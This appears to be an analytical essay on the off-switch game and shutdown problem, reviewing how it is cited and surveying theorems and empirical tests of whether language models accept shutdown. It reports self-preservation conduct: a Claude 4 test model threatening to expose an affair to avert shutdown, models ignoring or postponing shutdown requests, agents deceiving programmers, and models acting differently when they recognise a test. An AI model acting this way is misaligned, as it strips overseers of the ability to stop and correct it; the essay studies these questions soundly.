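Neth also presents a more general dilemma. Strong assumptions about AI agents allow interesting proofs, but these proofs may not apply to the agents people build. Weak assumptions cover more agents but prove little. Neth leaves open the possibility of assumptions between the two.

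### Robots that learn from reported preferences

Harriet's answers can also look unreliable because the question forces her to choose between options she can't compare, a case Benavoli and colleagues consider in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Suppose she finds a seaside hotel and a mountain hotel so different that neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If Robbie keeps making her pick one, she may say seaside on Monday and mountain on Thursday.

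A robot that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will treat this as an error. It may then defer to her less on other questions, even though she made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues want robots to allow for the answer "I can't compare them". They note that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences requires people to pick one of two answers, so the data don't show when someone couldn't compare them.

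The same three researchers had earlier rebuilt the off-switch game around this sort of data. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first reports some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses her reports to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then chooses between making it, keeping to the best one she knows and asking her.

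In a simulation, 1,000 people each reported 30 comparisons, with some random errors. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of their tastes never asked, while robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did. This follows from the original result that a robot with no doubt gains nothing by asking, so the simulation illustrates the mathematics rather than testing it. It is still a useful warning to engineers, because a system can have very little evidence about what someone wants and yet act as though it were certain, because nobody built it to track its uncertainty.

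Benavoli and colleagues also find that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain what the human wants never asks her, even if she makes no mistakes. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a robot for sending messages. Russell's suggested penalty for interrupting Harriet would go against this advice.

### Ranking deference above the task

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the conditions for deference more carefully than most retellings: well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and no other source of the same information. Garber and colleagues' examples add the condition that the human knows the relevant things the robot knows, or that the robot can tell her.

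A designer who can't guarantee all this could give the robot a different reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking shutdown instructions strictly above everything else, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh obedience. If the robot instead adds up scores, and obeying an instruction is worth 100 while finishing a task is worth 150, it will finish the task. Raising the 100 helps only until a more valuable task comes along. The term "non-Archimedean" in their title means that some values are infinitely larger than others.

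The human's preference also has to depend on what she has said, or the robot would switch itself off. She prefers it to be off if she has told it to shut down, and on if she hasn't. Benavoli and colleagues write that this meets the requirements of the shutdown problem in theory, but admit a robot would struggle to learn such a preference from data.

Nayebi applies a similar ranking directly to Garber and colleagues' game and adds messages from the robot to the human. The robot scores 1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting or switching itself off. It therefore waits regardless of what either of them knows or how often the human errs.

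According to Nayebi, the original robot may wait less when the human knows more because waiting gives her information. This explains only part of the effect, since Garber and colleagues also found it with a human who infers nothing from the robot's waiting. But Nayebi's solution doesn't depend on the explanation, because the score for waiting is the same in every situation.

Nayebi also proves that a perfectly corrigible robot can still do harm. If Robbie correctly believes that a hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, and always waits for her decision, she will be worse off than with no robot if she chooses wrongly more than 69 per cent of the time. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average assumes that they stop the robot whenever their information suggests they should, and that the robot being off is not itself harmful on average.

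In the file example too, Harriet does worse if Robbie always waits and can't tell her which code it has, getting 1 on average instead of 1.75. But Nayebi's robot can send messages and is not allowed to lie. If it tells her whether the code is old or new, she gets 2, more than she would get from any robot that silently bypassed her.

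## The game cited as support for the prediction that AI will resist shutdown

Neth and Garber's team both found cases where an uncertain robot bypasses its user, but only in special circumstances, such as when the robot has code that only it can see or when answers may mislead. Some writers cite the original game for the much broader claim that AI will resist being switched off, although the game's main theorem describes a robot that leaves its switch alone.

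Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) cites the off-switch game to support the prediction that AI will resist shutdown. Her article, *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, was written for general readers for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. It appeared in December 2024, shortly after a safety test in which OpenAI's o1 model sometimes attempted to escape when it faced shutdown. To explain why a machine might do that without fearing death, she distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it reach its terminal goals. For a runner whose terminal goal is to finish a marathon, buying new trainers is an instrumental goal.

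Staying switched on helps with almost any goal. She writes that researchers had therefore long predicted that powerful goal-driven systems would try to stay on by default, even if their only goal was to fetch coffee. She says two papers, the 2015 one on corrigibility and "The Off-Switch Game", "have supported this prediction".

### What the paper offers the prediction

"The Off-Switch Game" begins with reasons to expect that AI will resist shutdown. According to its abstract, many standard designs for rational agents create strong incentives for self-preservation. The introduction repeats the arguments of Omohundro and Russell, and suggests that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, which had recently defeated one of the world's best Go players. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took these arguments from earlier writers in order to examine them, so the introduction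 adds no new support for Omohundro's prediction.

The paper adds Corollary 1, which covers a robot that is certain what its action is worth. The corollary proves a narrower version of the coffee robot's reasoning, with an exception for when the human will certainly choose as the robot would.

A defender of the article could point to the words "by default". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the robot that is certain of its objective "traditional", and observe that much AI research ignores uncertainty about how good an outcome is. If designers continue this way and their machines maximise expected utility, the corollary applies to those machines and the prediction follows. I think this defence is fair, but it depends on a premise about what people will build. The game can't establish that premise, because it takes the robot's design as given.

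The 2015 paper fits the prediction better than the off-switch game does. In its model, an agent with no reward for shutting down can do better by deceiving its programmers so that they don't press the button. Too large a reward for shutting down makes the agent seek shutdown instead, but this doesn't happen by default because someone has to add the reward.

### What the article leaves out

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, and two versions of Robbie have the same best estimate of what the hotel is worth to her.

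| Robbie's belief about the hotel | Book without asking | Defer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly worth 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Book |
| Anywhere from −40 to +60 | 10 | 16.7 | Defer |

Both rows come from the same formula in the paper. A reader who learns only that the paper supports the prediction of resistance has heard about only the top row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the paper for the result in the bottom row. They write in their conclusion that agents uncertain about their utility function "have incentives to accept or seek out human oversight".

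The theorem also bears on Hastings-Woodhouse's claim that "survival is a prerequisite for achieving any goal". Robbie's goal is to do what is good for Harriet, and if the hotel is worth −20 to her, Robbie achieves that goal better by being off than by booking. Robbie knows this in advance, so it has a reason to stay on only when that would help her. Hastings-Woodhouse says more cautiously a little later that survival is an instrumental goal for almost any terminal goal, which allows for exceptions like Robbie. The paper is still an odd one to cite in support of the general claim, because its game is an example of such an exception.

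In the article's closing paragraphs, Hastings-Woodhouse does mention researchers who are exploring whether making AI uncertain about its goals might help, but she warns that such solutions may not be ready in time, "if they work at all". Her caution is reasonable given what Carey and others found when the robot's beliefs are wrong. But she cites nobody for the idea, so readers can't tell that it is the main idea of a paper she cited much earlier as a source for the problem. The Future of Life Institute helped to fund that paper.

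She could have corrected the sentence by adding one clause, so that it said the 2017 paper found an incentive to disable the switch in machines that are certain of their objective, and an incentive to keep it in machines that serve people, are unsure what is good for those people and can rely on their judgement. The article's warning would still hold, because companies don't yet know how to build the second kind of machine. Her readers would also have learned that resistance to shutdown depends partly on how people design the machine, which matters to anyone deciding what to do about it.

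### Citing a worry and citing evidence for it

Suppose an engineer calculates that a new footbridge will sway when a crowd crosses it unless the builders fit dampers. Her paper supports the statements that engineers worry about swaying footbridges and that this bridge will sway without dampers. Someone who cites it to show that footbridges sway has left out the dampers, which were the point of the calculation.

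Research papers often cite the off-switch game in the first of these ways, without describing its result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, write that "a long-standing concern is that AI systems may resist shutdown", and cite six sources. Besides the game, these include the 2015 corrigibility paper, two newspaper and magazine articles, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer kills crew members. The list shows that people have worried about this for a long time, and the novel helps show that even though it isn't evidence of what real computers will do. The game belongs on the list for the same reason.

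Marklund and colleagues don't need the game for their argument either, because they describe a different way a machine could come to resist shutdown. They study agents whose designers or training data give credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In their main example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant stage worth −1, reaches a goal worth a large amount and then returns to the start. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

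Suppose the agent mistakenly scores the unpleasant stage as +1 because that stage leads somewhere good. By this faulty score, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant stage earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, at a true value of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 experiment, in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* learned its score from human judgements and stood at the top of a ladder indefinitely because the ladder led towards a key.

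They then apply the idea to shutdown with a hypothetical example. Suppose Harriet wants Robbie to switch itself off every evening, and Robbie has learned from her reactions that closing its programs is good. If closing a program scores 1 and switching off scores 20, Robbie can score higher by reopening and closing the same program more than twenty times, and it can continue indefinitely. It stays on because it has mistaken a step towards shutdown for something good in itself. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because this Robbie is certain that its faulty score is correct.

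The game's result can be described in a single sentence, as Farhad Davaripour does in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a 2026 paper about changing a small language model's answers to questions about shutdown. Davaripour writes that the game concerns a rational agent's incentives to allow interruption and "shows how uncertainty about its objective can affect those incentives". This is correct, though it doesn't say in which direction uncertainty affects them. In the introduction, Davaripour also cites the game without comment, next to two studies of language models, for the worry that a model may favour staying on when it should accept shutdown. That citation is fine, since the paper gives the game's result elsewhere.

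The machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki's page *Hadfield-Menell et al. (2017)* gets the result wrong. It states that an agent uncertain about its utility function "will be indifferent to shutdown". The 2015 approach achieved indifference at best, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their paper to improve on that. The summary also describes the robot that resists as "self-interested", but the robot in the game has no interests apart from Harriet's. The paper's abstract, just above the summary on the same page, is correct on both points.

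### When "might" is enough

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in Science, May 2024) calls on governments and companies to prepare for very capable AI. It cites the off-switch game three times, only to support its warnings about AI and never for the game's result about uncertainty. Three of the game's four inventors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, co-wrote the paper.

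Two of the citations come in a passage that starts from the assumption that AI systems already pursue undesirable goals. Such systems "could" use undesirable strategies as a means to an end, and to avoid human intervention they "might" copy themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms do. The game is the only reference cited for the words about avoiding intervention. The game does not include servers, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the robot's first option as bypassing human oversight by any means, and gave disabling the switch as one example. A robot that copied itself somewhere out of Harriet's reach would be taking that option.

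The third citation supports a statement about failures seen "only in theory or lab experiments", including AI systems that exploit weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms to advance a goal. The game is theoretical, and its robot gains by getting around the off switch if it is certain that its action is good and knows that the human makes mistakes.

None of the three sentences misrepresents what the game predicts. A claim that something "might" happen needs only one case in which it would, and Corollary 1 provides one. The supposition in the passage also brings its AI systems closer to that case, because a machine that pursues a bad goal without doubting it is much more like the coffee robot than like an uncertain Robbie. Bengio and colleagues could have mentioned the remedy in their list of research problems, particularly as three of them had helped to invent it.

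The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, attributes to "some experts" the belief that sufficiently capable AI may be hard to control. It distinguishes whether AI systems will develop the abilities needed to undermine human control from whether they would use them. The off-switch game can help only with the second question. Its rules give Robbie the ability to disable the switch, so the mathematics doesn't show how hard that would be for a real machine.

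### From "might" to "would"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He writes that a system may realise it can't achieve its goals once it is off and so "would resist becoming disabled", and he cites the game as the source.

Theorem 1 shows that "would resist" does not follow from "can't achieve its goals". Robbie can't book a hotel while it is off, yet it still does better by leaving Harriet the switch. The inference holds only if the system also expects that a human pressing the switch would make things worse by the system's own standards.

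Yampolskiy then quotes the paper's warning that a robot with another source of information, such as Harriet's old hotel reviews, may disable its switch and learn from that source first. He presents this as an obstacle to using the game's solution in practice, which it is. It also supports his worry more strongly than anything in the paper's introduction, because it applies to the kind of robot the paper recommends.

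He also quotes the complaint by Wängberg and colleagues about bell curves and soft-max errors, which doesn't touch Theorem 1.

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites the game in a footnote that begins "For the theoretical prediction". The prediction is that a sufficiently capable AI agent can model the mechanisms meant to stop it and act to defeat them, and Perez adds that controlled tests and a real incident have since confirmed it. But in the off-switch game, every version of Robbie can disable the switch and only some gain by doing so, so capability doesn't determine whether Robbie resists.

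The same footnote cites a paper by Thornley, which supports the prediction much better. As Perez explains in the main text, Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents which meet some modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. A writer who needs a formal result about resistance can cite these theorems without omitting their paper's main finding.

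Perez's *The Law of Stop* presents the game as a prediction of resistance. It later describes the game's central idea, keeping the agent uncertain about its objective, but credits it to Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Perez also somewhat overstates the idea, writing that Russell argues "only" such an agent will reliably allow people to switch it off. In the passage Perez quotes, Russell claims that uncertain machines will allow it, not that no others would. Perez's next paragraph describes an exception, Conitzer's agent, which has shutdown as its main goal.

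These examples show that careful people can cite the game as evidence of the danger that AI will resist shutdown, yet omit its main result. Finding out how common this is would require checking everything that cites the paper.

A more accurate citation would have strengthened Perez's argument. Perez wants the law to require ways of stopping an AI agent that don't depend on its cooperation, such as revoking its passwords or cutting its connections. In the off-switch game, that amounts to removing the robot's option to act without asking, so that it can only defer or switch itself off. The case for doing this requires only some chance that the robot's belief is wrong, not a prediction that machines will resist.

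For example, suppose Robbie believes a hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet, and she errs 5 per cent of the time. Robbie would then book without asking. Forcing it to ask leaves her 1.55 worse off on average if its belief is right, but 6.7 better off if the true range is −40 to +60. Harriet is therefore better off with a switch that Robbie can't bypass if the chance that Robbie has made this mistake is more than about 19 per cent. If the possible harm were larger, a much smaller chance would be enough.

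## A 2026 argument that uses the game against shutdown fears

Writers who cite the game as a warning leave out the case in which the robot gains by keeping its off switch. The philosopher David Thorstad uses that case to argue against the warning. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, released in June 2026, he includes the game among formal results that people have used to argue that shutting down a dangerous AI would not be so difficult.

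Thorstad is answering an argument about human extinction and disasters of similar size. Sceptics say that if an AI misbehaved that badly, people would turn it off. The usual reply is that it is hard to design a capable agent that lets people turn it off. Thorstad thinks this reply depends on assumptions that its supporters haven't defended, though he doesn't claim that shutdown will be easy.

His version of the shutdown problem is also less demanding than the usual one. The agent has to obey a stop request, and refrain from preventing one, only when carrying on would lead to such a catastrophe. An agent that ignores a stop request while tidying a spreadsheet can still meet this requirement. He also drops the ban on causing a stop request, because it may be good for an agent that is about to do something catastrophic to encourage people to stop it.

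### Asking the dog to drop it

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. The agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. Since most agents can achieve more by staying on, this looks like bad news for our ability to shut them down.

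Thorstad replies with a story about walking his dog. The dog picks up something disgusting, which he would prefer to eat if left to himself, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Nobody has asked Thornley's agent for anything, so in Thorstad's view the theorem describes only the preferences an agent has before anyone asks it to do something.

Thorstad therefore adds an opening move in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. A request gives the agent evidence that continuing could be very bad. Tampering with the button would then also defy an order, which an agent that respects human preferences will care about. He expects many such agents to comply.

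Suppose Robbie has a plan that is worth 10 to Harriet, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that it ends in a disaster worth −5,000. The plan is worth about 5 on average, so Robbie would go ahead. Harriet objects to 90 per cent of the plans that would end in disaster and, by mistake, to 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 such plans, she objects to 90 disasters and 999 harmless plans. More than nine in ten of her objections are mistakes, but the plans she objects to are worth about −404 on average, so Robbie should stop whenever she objects.

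If the disaster were worth only −50, those plans would still be worth about 5 on average, and Robbie would carry on. The argument is therefore strongest for the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind, provided people can foresee them. If Harriet objected to harmless plans as often as to disastrous ones, Robbie would learn nothing from her request.

Thorstad calls this the lesson of "one standard solution to the shutdown problem", meaning assistance games and the off-switch game. "Solution" is too strong, for the reasons Carey and others gave. A footnote cites Neth's objections, which concern robots that distrust their own learning or the human's answers, but it doesn't mention Carey's robot with the faulty formula. That robot is a more awkward case for Thorstad because no request could have changed its decision.

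### Before anyone asks

Thorstad's agent chooses after the human has spoken, whereas the robot in the off-switch game chooses first and could disable the switch before Harriet says anything. The order matters because an agent that foresees an unwelcome request might try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. In Thorstad's own version of the problem, the agent must not do this. The dog example doesn't help here, because the dog doesn't plan that far ahead.

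The game is more useful here. When Robbie's belief runs from −40 to +60, leaving Harriet free to choose is worth 18 to Robbie. The bookings she allows are worth 30 on average, so if disabling the switch only turned presses into non-presses, as in Thornley's model, Robbie might expect 30 every time. But disabling it also lets through the bookings she would have stopped, so Robbie would expect only 10.

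Robbie can therefore be indifferent to tampering in itself and still have a reason to leave the switch alone. Thorstad makes the general point that Thornley's condition can hold in an assistance game without having the same implications. This answers Thornley better than the dog example does, provided the robot has the right goal.

### The same request to a robot with another goal

Now suppose Harriet makes her request to a fixed-objective agent that scores 10 for completing the plan and 0 for being off, regardless of what happens to anyone. It can conclude, as Robbie did, that the chance of disaster has risen from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent, but its score stays the same because the scoring doesn't count the disaster.

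The request gave Robbie a reason to stop, but it gives this agent a stronger reason to resist, because the agent can infer from it that somebody will probably try to use the switch. If the chance of that rises from 1 to 90 per cent, the value to the agent of disabling the switch rises from 0.1 to 9.

Some agents with the wrong goal would not resist shutdown. Thorstad observes that an existential catastrophe would thwart many goals. For instance, a robot that scores a point for each cup of coffee its customers drink needs those customers to stay alive.

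But in general, a shutdown request gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares about what the request is evidence of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot care about this from the start. People who fear that AI will resist shutdown doubt that designers know how to do that, so citing the game against them assumes a large part of what they dispute.

The theorem also doesn't show how hard such a robot is to build, which is what Thorstad and his opponents are arguing about. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 paper about why agents with a settled goal would count human override as a loss, uses the game more carefully. It presents deference based on uncertainty as the strongest available reply to its own argument, but treats such an agent as something researchers are aiming for.

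### Who has to defend the assumption

Thorstad anticipates this objection. He accepts that his opponents could assume that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. But he thinks they must formulate and defend that assumption. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. He thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes an existential catastrophe after people have warned it not to.

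The arithmetic partly supports him, because when the stakes are high, an agent will stop even if it cares only a little about people. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing the plan and subtracts some fraction of any harm to Harriet. After her request, the expected harm is about 413, so the agent stops if it gives her losses at least a fortieth of the weight she does. With the smaller disaster, worth −50, it would stop only if it gave her losses about two and a half times the weight she does.

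The risk that a robot will be confused is harder to dismiss than the risk that it won't care about people. Carey's faulty robot aimed only at Harriet's good, but one mistyped sign made it treat her objections as mistakes. Thorstad can fairly ask how often designers would make such an error and fail to catch it, since Carey's example doesn't show this. The comparison with a dog doesn't show it either, because people know from long experience what a disobedient dog will and won't do, and they have no such experience with machines more capable than themselves.

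If people claim to have proved that shutdown will be hard, it is reasonable to ask them to defend their assumption. But that doesn't justify relying on the opposite assumption. An engineer who plans to trust a machine's concern for people needs evidence that the machine has it.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to draw a general conclusion about what training produces. As Thorstad explains their model, an agent learns a reward function that fits everything it encountered in training, and every function that fits is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or move to various states it never encountered in training. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can return to repeatedly produces another function that is just as likely. If the agent cares enough about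 the future, this new function does not favour shutdown. With nine such states, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

Thorstad objects that training teaches more than this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and having more bad options, such as using the snake to scare children, hardly makes theft more likely. He argues that current AI systems likewise learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, though imperfectly. He grants that developers may give their systems too little practice with shutdown requests, which is a concern about how people train AI that experiments can examine.

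### What language models have done

The best-known example in Thorstad's discussion comes from a test of Anthropic's Claude 4. The model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad spends longer on a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

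When the user's message also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left its rate at 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

GPT-5 and o3 behaved rather like the dog. They kept working when given only a task and a notice of shutdown, but stopped when asked to allow the shutdown. Grok 4 fits the comparison much less well. Thorstad stresses that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, that nobody would have suffered significant harm in the test, and that one study of one task is a weak basis for broad conclusions.

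He also cites Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, who found that clearer instructions, which strengthened the request and explained how to comply, eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested. The models still complied when they were told that the shutdown would wipe them and that a more capable system would replace them, which is when a drive to survive should have been most apparent.

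This is good evidence that confusion over instructions caused much of the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models weren't reasoning like the coffee robot. A model could work out that shutdown would stop it finishing the maths and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. How it would behave if nobody had thought to give that instruction is a separate question.

Biyani and five colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models in October 2026. In their main tests, a model could check a signature to find out whether a stop request came from its trusted operator. In earlier runs, the request was plain text that the model had no way to verify. The rates below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

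| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models complied much better when they had the signature check and its accompanying reminder. This supports Thorstad's suggestion that people should make shutdown requests clear. Grok 4.6 also did far better here than Grok 4 had in the maths test, although the two tests are too different to measure how much the models improved.

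The model sometimes failed to comply even when it knew a request was genuine. On recorded sessions with real software developers, about 61 per cent of the failures, fewer than 200 cases out of 21,000, came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some of these may have been accidental, since in nearly a fifth of the failures that Biyani and colleagues classified on this set, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

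These low rates are weak evidence about the agents that Thorstad's opponents fear. The models were pursuing newly assigned tasks, and Biyani and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how a model would act on a harmful goal it had picked up in training. The tests also gave models no chance to prevent the request, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never asking would have scored as fully compliant.

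A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for both sets of benchmark tasks but 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The developer sessions are therefore the more convincing evidence, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had no failures on them. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies here.

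### Why the tests neither confirm nor refute the game

In one of the October tests, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it, explaining that it had finished its fix but hadn't submitted it. A fixed-objective agent would do this if its objective were to submit the fix. A robot that cared only about its user might do the same if it was sure that she would want the finished work and that she had overlooked it. In the off-switch game, a confident robot bypasses a human who is likely to be mistaken.

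A model that stops is just as hard to interpret. Its developers may have trained it to put stop instructions above everything else, or it may have responded to signs that it was in a test. Stopping does not require uncertainty about Harriet's preferences, since a kettle has no such uncertainty and still stops when she presses its button.

Theorem 1 applies to a machine that maximises the human's expected utility, thinks its action might help or harm her, and faces a human who chooses well. Nobody has shown that any of the tested models meets these conditions. A model that resists shutdown may be a different kind of agent from Robbie, so its resistance would not disprove the theorem. Compliance may also have a cause unrelated to the theorem.

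Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for carrying on, such as putting the task first or finding the request suspicious, but they warn that these reasons don't establish the underlying motivation. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour adjusted a small model's internal activity to make it accept shutdown. The method changed only four answers. All four were in scenarios about shutting down Qwen itself rather than another program, but Davaripour doesn't take a preference for staying on as evidence of a survival instinct.

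Comparing different kinds of request comes closer to the game. The rational Harriet's decision matters to Robbie because, unlike a lightning strike, it depends on whether the action is good for her. Some of the requests from Biyani and colleagues likewise gave more information than others about the value of the work. On all three sets of tasks, models least often ignored the request that said the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. Another request warned that the model had nearly used up its text budget, which is no evidence of whether the fix is good. Models ignored that one most often on one of the sets.

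That is roughly what one would expect from Robbie. One would also expect it from a machine whose only goal is to finish its task, since it can't usefully finish a task that no longer exists. In the developer sessions, models most often ignored a plain request to stop that gave no reason.

A more informative experiment would vary how reliable the human is. Suppose a model is unsure whether a booking would help or harm its user, with the same belief as Robbie's, from −40 to +60. In some runs it learns that the user makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, whether the booking is good or bad, and in others 45 per cent. A model that decides as Robbie does should accept her decision in the first case and overrule it in the second, because deferring to her is better only when her error rate is below about 31 per cent. A model that has learned to stop when told would obey in both cases, and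 many people would prefer that model.
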